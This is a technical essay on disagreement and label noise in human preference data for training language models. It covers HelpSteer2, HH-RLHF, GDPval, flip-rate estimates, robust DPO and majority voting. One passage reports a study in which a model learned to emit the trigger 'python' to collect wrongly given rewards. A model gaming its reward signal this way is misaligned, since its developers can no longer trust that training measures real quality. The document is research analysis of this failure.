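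In HelpSteer2, measured agreement between raters depends heavily on how it is calculated. Raters scored the helpfulness of each response separately. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the initial scores and 0.706 for the final ones, after the developers kept only the scores from the three raters who agreed most on each response and a contractor carried out further quality checks.

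Zhang and colleagues used all the original labels, including those on comparisons that the public dataset omits because raters disagreed so much. They calculated each rater's preference by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other, which gave the 0.389 in the table. Subtraction keeps the errors in both scores but removes anything that raises or lowers them together, such as a rater's general leniency. Of the three figures, 0.389 is the best for judging preference labels, because it concerns the choice between responses and nobody selected the labels for agreement.

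HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 is close to the 0.878 that Wang and colleagues reached for HelpSteer2's direct preferences, where filtering raised the figure from 0.489. If HelpSteer3 used similar filtering, 0.890 also overstates how much the raters agreed. Its weighted kappa was above 0.8 in every subject, including programming and science, but a subject average can hide lower agreement on hard comparisons.

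### How weak models raise GDPval's agreement

OpenAI's GDPval is among the most careful published comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to compare AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, such as law and nursing. On 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and the unlabelled results. Each model produced three results per task, and three experts judged each result.

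A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, worth about $86 at typical wages. At that price, the 263 judgments needed to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance would cost about $22,600.

The experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Guessers who call a tie a fifth of the time would be expected to agree 52% of the time, so the experts as a group were clearly not guessing.

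However, agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts could tell these models' work from a professional's more easily and rarely preferred it. The win rates they report give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose two experts share only a general preference for the professional's work, and otherwise choose independently of the task. Leaving ties aside, they would agree this often:

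| Model | How often experts preferred its work | Agreement from the general preference alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |

Experts could agree about GPT-4o more often than the overall 70.8% just by sharing a general preference for or against its work, without agreeing at all about which tasks it had done well. A general preference doesn't raise agreement about a model that wins half the time, so the pooled figure overstates agreement on close pairs. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so 70.8% is a poor guide to how well experts would agree about the work of today's much stronger systems.

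Experts who generally prefer better work aren't guessing, provided they don't know who produced it. But the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Any experts who recognised AI work and marked it down for being AI would agree with each other regardless of its quality.

Some evidence suggests that the experts also agreed about individual pieces of work. OpenAI showed other experts a set of GPT-5 results that had lost to the professional's, and they rated GPT-5's version better about 23% of the time. We would expect about 39% if their judgments were unrelated to the first expert's. But the rating options revealed that the first expert had preferred the professional's work, which may have influenced the later ratings.

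Experts had also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, so it should be possible to calculate agreement on the hardest tasks alone.

### Why raters diverge

Zhang and colleagues conducted the largest study of why raters disagree. They looked at comparisons on which raters preferred opposite responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. After reading 100 from each dataset, they drew up ten reasons for disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each to test whether they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

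| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems or stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
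| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several reasons. In one MultiPref comparison, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A person could reasonably prefer either response. Errors in a response played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the rest reflect individual taste.

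That conclusion goes further than the classification supports. The researchers knew that raters had disagreed and were looking for a reason, and two responses to almost any prompt differ in length. If length also differs in 40% of the comparisons on which everyone agreed, it explains little of the disagreement. They could have settled this by classifying some undisputed comparisons in the same way, without revealing which were which. A difference in length is also compatible with guessing, since raters may be unable to choose between a long response and a short one.

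A second result is better evidence that disagreement is systematic. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict, from the text alone, which comparisons would strongly divide raters. They measured how often a model assigned a higher risk of disagreement to a disputed comparison than to an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their best models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. If every label had the same chance of being wrong, nothing in the text could predict where raters would disagree.

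Disagreement could also be predictable because it is concentrated on near-equal responses, where labelers are most likely to guess. But using a small gap between a standard reward model's scores to predict disagreement scored only 0.40 to 0.49, and Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed at a nearly constant rate however closely matched the models were. Neither result suggests that closeness explains most disagreements. Still, a score of 0.65 is modest, so much of the disagreement could still be random.

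Raters' own explanations are only weak evidence against this account. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons HelpSteer2 raters gave for their preferences. Only 5.9% mentioned style, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance worked. But that count excludes length and complexity, which HelpSteer2 treats as separate qualities and which are among the main causes in the table above. People may also be unaware of what swayed them, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses suggests.

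### How many HH-RLHF labels are wrong?

Other researchers treat disagreement as noise and estimate a flip rate, the share of labels that point to the wrong response. HH-RLHF has attracted several such estimates, and they range from about a quarter to well over a third. Each depends on a different assumption:

| Evidence | Implied flip rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers match 63% of raters' choices | 25% | Researchers and raters are equally accurate, with independent errors |
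| New participants match 56.1% of the labels | 33% | Participants and labels are equally accurate, with independent errors |
| 25.8% of labels contradict most of a committee of reward models | 26% | The committee's majority is right |
| A program flags 39% of the data | 39% | A response's text shows whether it won |

In Wu's choice-blindness study, which drew its pairs from a pool of 300, participants' choices matched the labels 56.1% of the time. Even if we count each pair only once, this is slightly better than chance (p is about 0.035), with a 95% interval from about 50% to 62%.

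Participants disagreed with 44% of the dataset's labels, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of those labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels could range from zero, if the labels were always right, to 44%, if the participants were. The 33% in the table assumes that the labels and the participants were wrong equally often.

Wu points out that 56.1% is even lower than the original 63%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The study used only short exchanges, and its participants chose the "better" response, while some of the original raters judged harmlessness in particular. Someone who picks the more informative answer to a dangerous question may contradict the original label without guessing.

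The committee estimate comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which scored the HH-RLHF pairs with eight leading reward models. All eight agreed with the human label on 37.1% of pairs, only one to three agreed on 18.7%, and none agreed on 7.1%.

These figures also give rare evidence about harder pairs, if model disagreement is a sign of difficulty. The human label went against the majority of the eight models at least 33% of the time when they were split, compared with 16% when they were unanimous. The human label doesn't affect whether the models agree with each other, so dividing the pairs this way isn't circular. However, the majority is probably less reliable when the models are split, so some of the extra mismatches may be model errors. The models may also share biases that people don't have, because many reward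 models are trained on similar data.

Yeh and colleagues then had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". They examined pairs where these people and all eight models rejected the original label, and found that about 64% were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the preferred response suggested board games again. But pairs that all eight models rejected make up 7.1% of the dataset, so plain mistakes among them account for at most about 4.6% of all labels.

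When the three people couldn't agree, plain mistakes explained only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria or different standards for the same criterion. The paper calls these labels unreliable, but this finding supports Zhang and colleagues' view that many disagreements aren't errors.

The 39% estimate is much weaker. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program that flags data whose label conflicts with a classifier's prediction, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples. But HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, half the number of samples, so the program appears to have classified each response separately, as a winner or a loser.

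But whether a response wins depends on the response it is compared with. A mediocre answer beats a bad one and loses to a good one, and the classifier is given only the mediocre answer. Paired responses also share the whole preceding conversation, so the classifier is often given two very similar texts with opposite labels. It would flag many of these texts even if every label were correct.

The results for other datasets fit this explanation. The program flagged 47.8% of SHP, which records preferences between Reddit comments, but only 1.4% to 6.1% of three datasets that score each response individually. Pan and colleagues take this range as evidence that noise varies between datasets, but much of the variation may come from the format of the labels, so the 39% is not a usable flip rate.

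All four estimates also assume that each pair has one right answer, but matters of taste, like the necklace question, don't have one. None of the estimates uses repeated judgments, which would help distinguish guesses from firm differences of opinion.

### How much guesswork a pooled figure can hide

Published figures are strong evidence that raters beat chance on most of these datasets as a whole. They leave a lot of room for guessing on the hard part. In the earlier model of clear comparisons and coin tosses, the share of coin tosses is 2(1 − A), where A is overall agreement. This is the most guesswork that is compatible with the agreement rate:

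| Dataset | Agreement | Largest possible share of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Early instruction-following data | 73% | 54% |
| GDPval | 70.8% | 58% |
| HH-RLHF | 63% | 74% |

The real shares are probably lower, because people also disagree about comparisons they have some skill at judging. But even at 73% agreement, the labels on more than half the comparisons could be no better than chance.

Pooled labels are more useful for ranking models, though less so than Jha's stable six-model ranking suggests. That ranking was stable partly by luck, because the gaps between some of the models were very small. Jha estimates that switching from one group of raters to the other would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

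Very little is available on hard comparisons alone. *ReFigBench* sorts its comparisons by closeness, but reports how well an automated judge agrees with people, not how well people agree with each other. The narrow margins between models on Chatbot Arena don't show whether voters agree about particular answers. In PRISM, no two people rated the same exchange, so agreement can't be measured. None of the datasets in the first table comes with a permutation test on hard comparisons selected independently of the labels.

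Anyone could run such a test on MultiPref, which keeps each rater's labels separate. Each comparison has four raters, who form six pairs, so about 1,100 hard comparisons, roughly a tenth of the dataset, would be enough to detect raters who pick the better response 60% of the time, before allowing for ties. Response B won 1.78 times as often as A, so unless the records show that the sides were randomized for each rater, the test should estimate chance agreement by shuffling each rater's choices across comparisons instead of assuming that A and B are equally likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues have also released the individual HelpSteer2 labels, which would allow a second test on different raters.

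## What training on mostly random labels does

The published agreement figures are consistent with more than half the labels in a large dataset being random, yet models trained on such datasets improve. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, so a model can learn even when 40% of its labels favor the wrong response. But it learns much less from each label, and errors that consistently favor one kind of response do not cancel out.

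### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose each label points the right way with probability a, whatever the pair, and the wrong way with probability ε = 1 − a, the flip rate. If error-free labels would favour response A with probability p, the noisy labels favour it with probability

½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

Flips therefore shrink A's lead by a factor of 2a − 1, but they can't reverse it while a is above 50%. At a flip rate of 40%, the factor is 0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a response two points ahead should win 88% of the time, but it wins only 57.6% of the noisy labels. A reward model that fits those labels still ranks the two responses correctly, but with a gap of only 0.31 points instead of two.

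A smaller lead takes more labels to detect, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. A label with accuracy a is therefore worth roughly (2a − 1)² of a clean one:

| Accuracy of the labels | Flip rate | Share of each lead that remains | Worth of one label | Clean labels that 100,000 would replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 1/4 | 25,000 |
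| 60% | 40% | 20% | 1/25 | 4,000 |
| 55% | 45% | 10% | 1/100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

This is the same formula as the one given earlier for kappa, so a kappa of 0.25 suggests that each label is worth about a quarter of a clean one. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent and equally common on every pair.

The rule is approximate, and it underestimates how many noisy labels are needed when a pair has an obvious winner. One clean label would settle such a pair. With labels that are 60% accurate, it takes about 65 for the majority to be right 95% of the time, rather than the 25 the rule gives.

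The rule also gives the wrong answer if the developer applies it to a pooled flip rate. Suppose the labels on the easy half of a dataset are all correct and those on the hard half are coin tosses. The overall flip rate is 25%, so under the rule each label is worth a quarter of a clean one. The true average is a half, because half the labels are clean and the rest are worth nothing. All the information in the labels is about the easy pairs, so a model trained on this dataset could do well on an overall benchmark without having learned anything from the hard comparisons.

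### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it in the training formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive such a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model being trained is to write it than the original model was. It then applies the logarithmic penalty used in reward model training to the difference between the two responses' scores.

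Robust DPO replaces that penalty, L, with

[(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

If the better response leads by two points, the penalty is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. At a flip rate of 40%, the corrected penalty is −3.87 for a correct label and 6.13 for a flipped one. Since 60% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.13, the same as with clean labels, so the model can learn the full gap between the responses.

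As the flip rate nears 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the two values move further apart. At 49%, a correct label contributes about −49 and a flipped one about +51. Their average is still 0.13, but estimating 0.13 from numbers a hundred apart takes an enormous dataset. At 50%, the formula divides by zero and the labels contain no information to recover. The correction restores the size of the gaps but adds no information. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs on clean data, which is the same discount as in the table because 1 − 2ε equals 2a − 1.

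Robust DPO also changes how strongly each label affects the model's updates. In ordinary DPO, each label's update has a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the model's scores come to match the label. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight, where ε is the flip rate. The constant is 2 at a flip rate of 40% and 24.5 at 49%, so the weight never shrinks to 0, even for wrong labels. If each pair has only one label, a large model could memorise the errors.

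The developer also has to know ε accurately. If the true flip rate is 45% and the developer assumes 40%, the corrected formula behaves as if a quarter of the labels were still flipped. If they assume 48%, the average penalty keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens, so training has no sensible stopping point. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of ε and checking each on held-out labels (cross-validation), but on hard comparisons those labels are nearly as noisy as the ones that need correcting.

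In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied 10,000 training pairs and scored the finished reviews from 0 to 1. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94. By the (2a − 1)² rule, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was apparently enough for such a simple task. But the researchers had dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, so the result is only weak evidence about hard comparisons.

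This assumes that flips are independent of content. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and raters always choose it. The flip rate is 40%, so by the rule a million labels should be as useful as 40,000 clean ones. But the labels are wrong in every pair where the longer response is worse, and only in those pairs. The model will learn to prefer longer responses, and no single value of ε can correct that.

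### Putting noise rates on one scale

Some researchers report label noise as the share of labels they flipped, and others as the share they replaced with random ones. A random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels flips only a quarter of them. Replacing all the labels flips half of them, which leaves pure noise, whereas flipping all of them would make every label mark the wrong choice.

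Most of these experiments start from human labels that already contain errors, so the shrinking factors multiply. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, half of each lead remains. If the researcher then flips another 30% at random, 0.4 of that half remains, which is 0.2 of the original lead and equals a true flip rate of 40%. Wu, who added flips to HH-RLHF, estimates that 10% to 15% of its labels were already wrong, but the estimates in the previous section start at 25%. The added rates in experiments on HH-RLHF therefore understate how noisy the training labels were.

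### Random flips do most of their damage near 50%

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early study of how performance falls as noise rises. The researchers used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as the truth, so their noise rates are true flip rates. They measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before preference training.

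When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but less than half at 50%, so training on purely random labels was worse than no preference training. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far training can move the model, did not generally reduce the drop in win rate.

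Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found a similar curve with a newer model. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose labels range from −3 to +3, and replaced some of the labels with a random draw from the seven levels. A random draw reverses a preference three times in seven and produces a tie once in seven. Counting a tie as half a flip, the flip rate is half the share replaced, as it is for coin tosses. The scores are from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers:

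| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| All | 50% | 53.2% |

Replacing the last quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy by 19 points, more than replacing the first three quarters did. With 75% replaced, the roughly 8,700 training labels were equivalent to about 540 clean ones, yet the reward model still ranked 72% of the pairs correctly. Part of that accuracy may come from what Llama had already learned, and a few hundred good labels might be enough to draw that out.

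Differences of a few points in this table could be due to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried shifting labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest when they shifted every label.

The decline is slow at first partly because extra labels have diminishing returns. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much a model's responses improve as the number of comparisons, M, increases. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of them. The improvement closely followed the square root of log M. If it were proportional to that, a flip rate of 25%, which reduces 300,000 labels to the equivalent of 75,000, would remove about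 6% of the improvement. A flip rate of 40% would remove about 14%, and 49% about 38%.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawing each choice at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same curve still fitted well, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in the improvement for the smallest reward model, compared with 99.2% without noise. More labels therefore kept helping even though a third of them were wrong. The good fit does not show how much the noise reduced quality.

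That 33.6% is less severe than it sounds, because labels drawn this way are wrong mostly on close pairs, where the wrong choice sacrifices little quality, and are mostly right on clear ones. The simulated rater also made independent errors and did not favor longer or more confident answers. People who lack the expertise to judge an answer may get pairs wrong even when the gap in quality is large.

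### Accuracy barely falls while the score gaps shrink

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it prefers the response that raters chose. Wu's experiments suggest that this check reveals label noise only when there is a lot of it. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

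| Labels flipped | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Measured accuracy falls only a little, partly because random flips leave the order of the responses intact on average. Errors in the test labels also shrink measured differences in accuracy, just as errors in gold labels do. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a true fall of about nine.

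The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved once Wu had flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu regards this as a loss of signal that ordinary accuracy checks miss. But the gap should shrink as labels become less reliable. By the formula for noisy labels, a gap of up to two points should halve at a flip rate of 20% to 25%, even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

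Whether smaller gaps matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. Picking the best of several responses depends only on how the scores rank them. Reinforcement learning usually weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so smaller gaps weaken the training unless the developer rescales the scores.

The rankings also changed. With 10% of the labels flipped, Wu's smaller reward model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on the original labels. The figure was 20% with 30% flipped and 44% with half flipped. Some of these differences would occur between any two training runs.

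Wu also tested how flipping labels affects the selection of responses. A language model wrote 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Wu then measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selection by that same model improved quality by 0.335 points, which is probably an overestimate because the model was scoring its own selections. The improvement shrank as Wu flipped more labels and disappeared at 50%.

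The noisy reward models' top scores still rose with the number of candidates, even for models trained on pure noise. This was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of four, whatever the scores mean. A developer who tracks only the reward model's own scores during selection will therefore see apparent progress even if the labels were worthless.

Reward models trained on pure noise still ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank, though Wu describes the scores as "ordered by length". The correlation between length and the scores themselves was only 0.15, about the same as for the model trained on the original labels. The random labels favoured neither long nor short responses, so the tendency must have come from the model or the training process.

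### Errors that lean one way

Wu next compared reversing labels on easy and hard pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps changed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps changed its ranking of 40%, almost as many as pure noise did. Wu argues that reward models learn a disproportionate amount from close pairs.

This is a harsh test, because Wu reversed every hard pair, while raters who were guessing would get only about half of them wrong. The experiment better represents raters who are all misled in the same way, such as by a confident tone. Gao and colleagues tested noise that fell mostly on close pairs but never made the wrong response more likely to win. At the same overall flip rate, it did no more harm than evenly spread noise. Guessing on hard comparisons therefore seems to do much less damage than being consistently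 wrong about them.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. In one condition they flipped labels at random, and in the other they chose the flips by length, so that the labels favoured shorter responses. The table gives the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly after ordinary DPO and after Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels:

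| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered ordinary DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by almost twelve. Dr.DPO did better than DPO at every level of random noise, but its score fell below 50% when 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length. Methods like Dr.DPO give less weight to labels that disagree with the model's predictions. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter responses, those labels are often the correct ones, which probably explains the result.

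Cho and colleagues were testing their own method, so comparisons between the methods deserve some caution, but all three did worse when labels were flipped by length than when they were flipped at random. With 40% of the labels flipped, their method scored 59.8% for random flips and 52.0% for length-based flips. It was also poor at identifying individual errors. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, only 30.1% of the labels in the fifth of pairs it weighted least were flipped.

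*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of training, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The paper reviews 58 studies and finds that the type of error mattered more than the error rate. In one experiment, wrongly rewarding answers that contained the trigger "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to produce the trigger. In another, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips.

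Models vary considerably in how much random noise they can tolerate, so a developer can't assume that a flip rate that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another. In the same series of experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of the questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate.

### Using training as a test

Training can also help show whether the labels on hard comparisons contain any signal. If they do, a reward model trained on some of them should predict the rest better than one trained on random labels. The test works like a permutation test, except that each repetition includes a training run:

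1. Divide the hard comparisons into a training set and a test set, keeping comparisons that share a prompt together.
2. Train a small reward model on the training labels and measure how many of the test labels it predicts.
3. For each training comparison, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse its labels. Train the same model again from the same starting point, and measure it on the same test labels, which stay as the raters gave them.
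4. Repeat step 3 at least 19 times, and calculate the p-value with the earlier formula, (1 + b)/(1 + m).

With 19 repetitions, the lowest possible p-value is 5%, so the real labels must outperform every shuffled set to pass. A test at the 1% level needs 99 repetitions, which is practical only with a small reward model and a modest number of comparisons.

If the labels pass this test, they contain a pattern that carries over to new comparisons, but that pattern may be a shared cue such as length. To check whether length fully explains the result, the developer can shuffle the training labels only among pairs with similar differences in length, as in the permutation test for shared cues. If the model trained on the real labels still does better than one trained on the shuffled labels, the real labels contain a pattern beyond length.

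Gold labels make the test more informative, because they show whether training on the raters' labels makes the model better at recognising quality. If the raters' labels are 60% accurate, the trained reward model can still be right 70% of the time, because training averages over many independent errors.

### Why shuffled labels are the right comparison

A model trained on random labels can score well above 50%, so checking whether the trained model beats 50% is not enough. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model entirely on random labels, and it ranked 66.8% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly. The model for which they replaced only half the labels scored lower, at 61.9%. On the harder conversation pairs, the all-random model scored 44.1%.

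Afsharrad and colleagues conclude from the model's overall score of 53.2% that it learned essentially nothing. That is a fair conclusion about the labels, but it doesn't make 50% the right baseline for every category. Wu's pure-noise models suggest one way a category's baseline could differ from 50%. A model that tends to score longer responses higher will beat 50% where correct answers are usually longer and fall below 50% where they are usually shorter.

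In the best-known example of improvement from random feedback, which Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Without the random control, the researchers would have credited the correct rewards with the full 29.1 points, although random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain.

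This contradicts the simple theory, in which errors in this kind of training multiply the signal by one minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. When both rates are ε, that factor is 1 − 2ε, the same as for preference labels. For random rewards it is zero, so the model should learn nothing. Gupta and Joshi review three competing explanations.

According to the first, the gain comes from clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the probability of a response. Clipping can favour responses the model was already likely to give, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, and doing so more often may have improved its answers.

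The second explanation is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on random rewards may simply have helped the model recall what it had memorised. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The third explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the original model. Its proponents argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

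Contamination fits some of the evidence well. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. In the original experiment, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. But memorising MATH-500 can't easily explain gains in other model families, so there may be more than one mechanism. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. They recommend reporting random-reward baselines, testing more than one model family and using benchmarks published after the model's training data ends.

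None of these mathematics experiments used preference labels, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a reward model. But the same precautions make sense. If a developer trains a model on experts' labels and its mathematics scores rise, only the gain beyond what shuffled labels produce is evidence about the labels. Repeating the comparison with a second model family and with newly written prompts is also worthwhile.

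### Why a failed training test proves little

The training test has low power on the labels that most need testing. If 2,000 hard labels are 60% accurate, they are worth about 80 clean ones, which may be too few for a reward model to learn anything about number theory. At 55% accuracy, they are worth 20. Detecting 60% accuracy by checking the raters against gold labels takes only 263 judgments, so a developer who has gold labels should do that first.

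Noise in the test labels also makes it harder to tell whether a reward model beats chance. If the raters are 60% accurate, a reward model that is right 70% of the time will match only 54% of their held-out labels. Distinguishing that 54% from chance takes about 1,644 independent test labels, compared with 66 gold labels.

Labels can also fail the test because the raters hold firm but opposite views, as in the example about disciplining a pet. If the raters split evenly, a reward model that gives each response a single score can't predict their choices better than chance. The developer can check for this by training a model that also receives each rater's identity and testing it on new comparisons from the same raters. For a fair comparison, the shuffled runs must also include the identities, with a separate coin toss for each rater's label.

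## Deciding what to do with the labels

Whether to train on the labels for hard comparisons depends on how often raters give the same answer when they see a comparison again, how often they agree with each other and, where gold labels exist, how accurate they are.

| Result on the hard comparisons | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement and agreement between raters are both at chance | Guessing, or responses too close to separate | Drop the labels or change the task |
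| Raters repeat their choices but agree with each other only at chance | Stable differences in values or criteria | Treat the comparisons as contested and keep the distribution of views |
| Raters agree with each other, but accuracy is at chance or below | A shared cue | Fix the cue; more votes won't help |
| Accuracy is low but above chance | A weak, real signal | Combine more labels or hire better raters |
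| Raters agree beyond the known cues, but there are no gold labels | A shared judgement, or a cue nobody listed | Use the labels provisionally and retest after training |
| The interval includes both chance and a useful level | Too few labels | Collect more before deciding |

A non-significant result is not enough to show that raters are at chance. Suppose the developer decides beforehand that labels are worth paying for if they are at least 60% accurate. If raters get 52 of 100 independent comparisons right, the 95% interval is 42% to 62%, so the last row applies. If they get 520 of 1,000 right, the interval is 49% to 55%. The raters may still have a little skill, but too little to be useful, so the developer can treat them as guessing.

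Changing the task usually means asking a narrower question. A rater who can't say which of two research reports is better may still be able to check whether a citation supports a claim.

### What a majority vote can add

If raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater, but weak raters improve slowly:

| Raters voting | Each 55% accurate | Each 60% accurate | Each 70% accurate |
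|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% | 84% |
| 25 | 69% | 85% | 98% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If all the raters follow the same cue, they all make the same choice, and a majority of 101 is still right only 55% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors on the same comparison reduces 101 votes to the equivalent of about nine independent ones, and the majority is then right about 62% of the time.

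Voting can also make the labels worse. Suppose raters are 70% accurate on half the comparisons and 40% accurate on the other half, where a confident tone misleads them. Their average accuracy is 55%. A majority vote of 101 raters gets nearly all of the first half right but only about 2% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 51%. The developer should therefore check both the individual raters and the majority vote against gold labels.

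Hiring better raters is often cheaper than collecting more votes. Five raters who are 70% accurate do as well as 101 who are 55% accurate. If the weaker raters charge $0.50 a label, 101 labels cost about $50, so the better raters save money at any price below about $10 a label. If the weaker raters tend to make the same errors, the better ones may be worth far more than $10 a label.

For training, it is usually more efficient to spread votes over different comparisons. By the earlier rule for valuing noisy labels, five labels that are 55% accurate are worth 0.05 clean labels if each covers a different comparison, but 0.035 if they are combined into one majority vote. Voting makes more sense when the developer needs the right answer to a particular comparison, or when new comparisons are expensive to produce.

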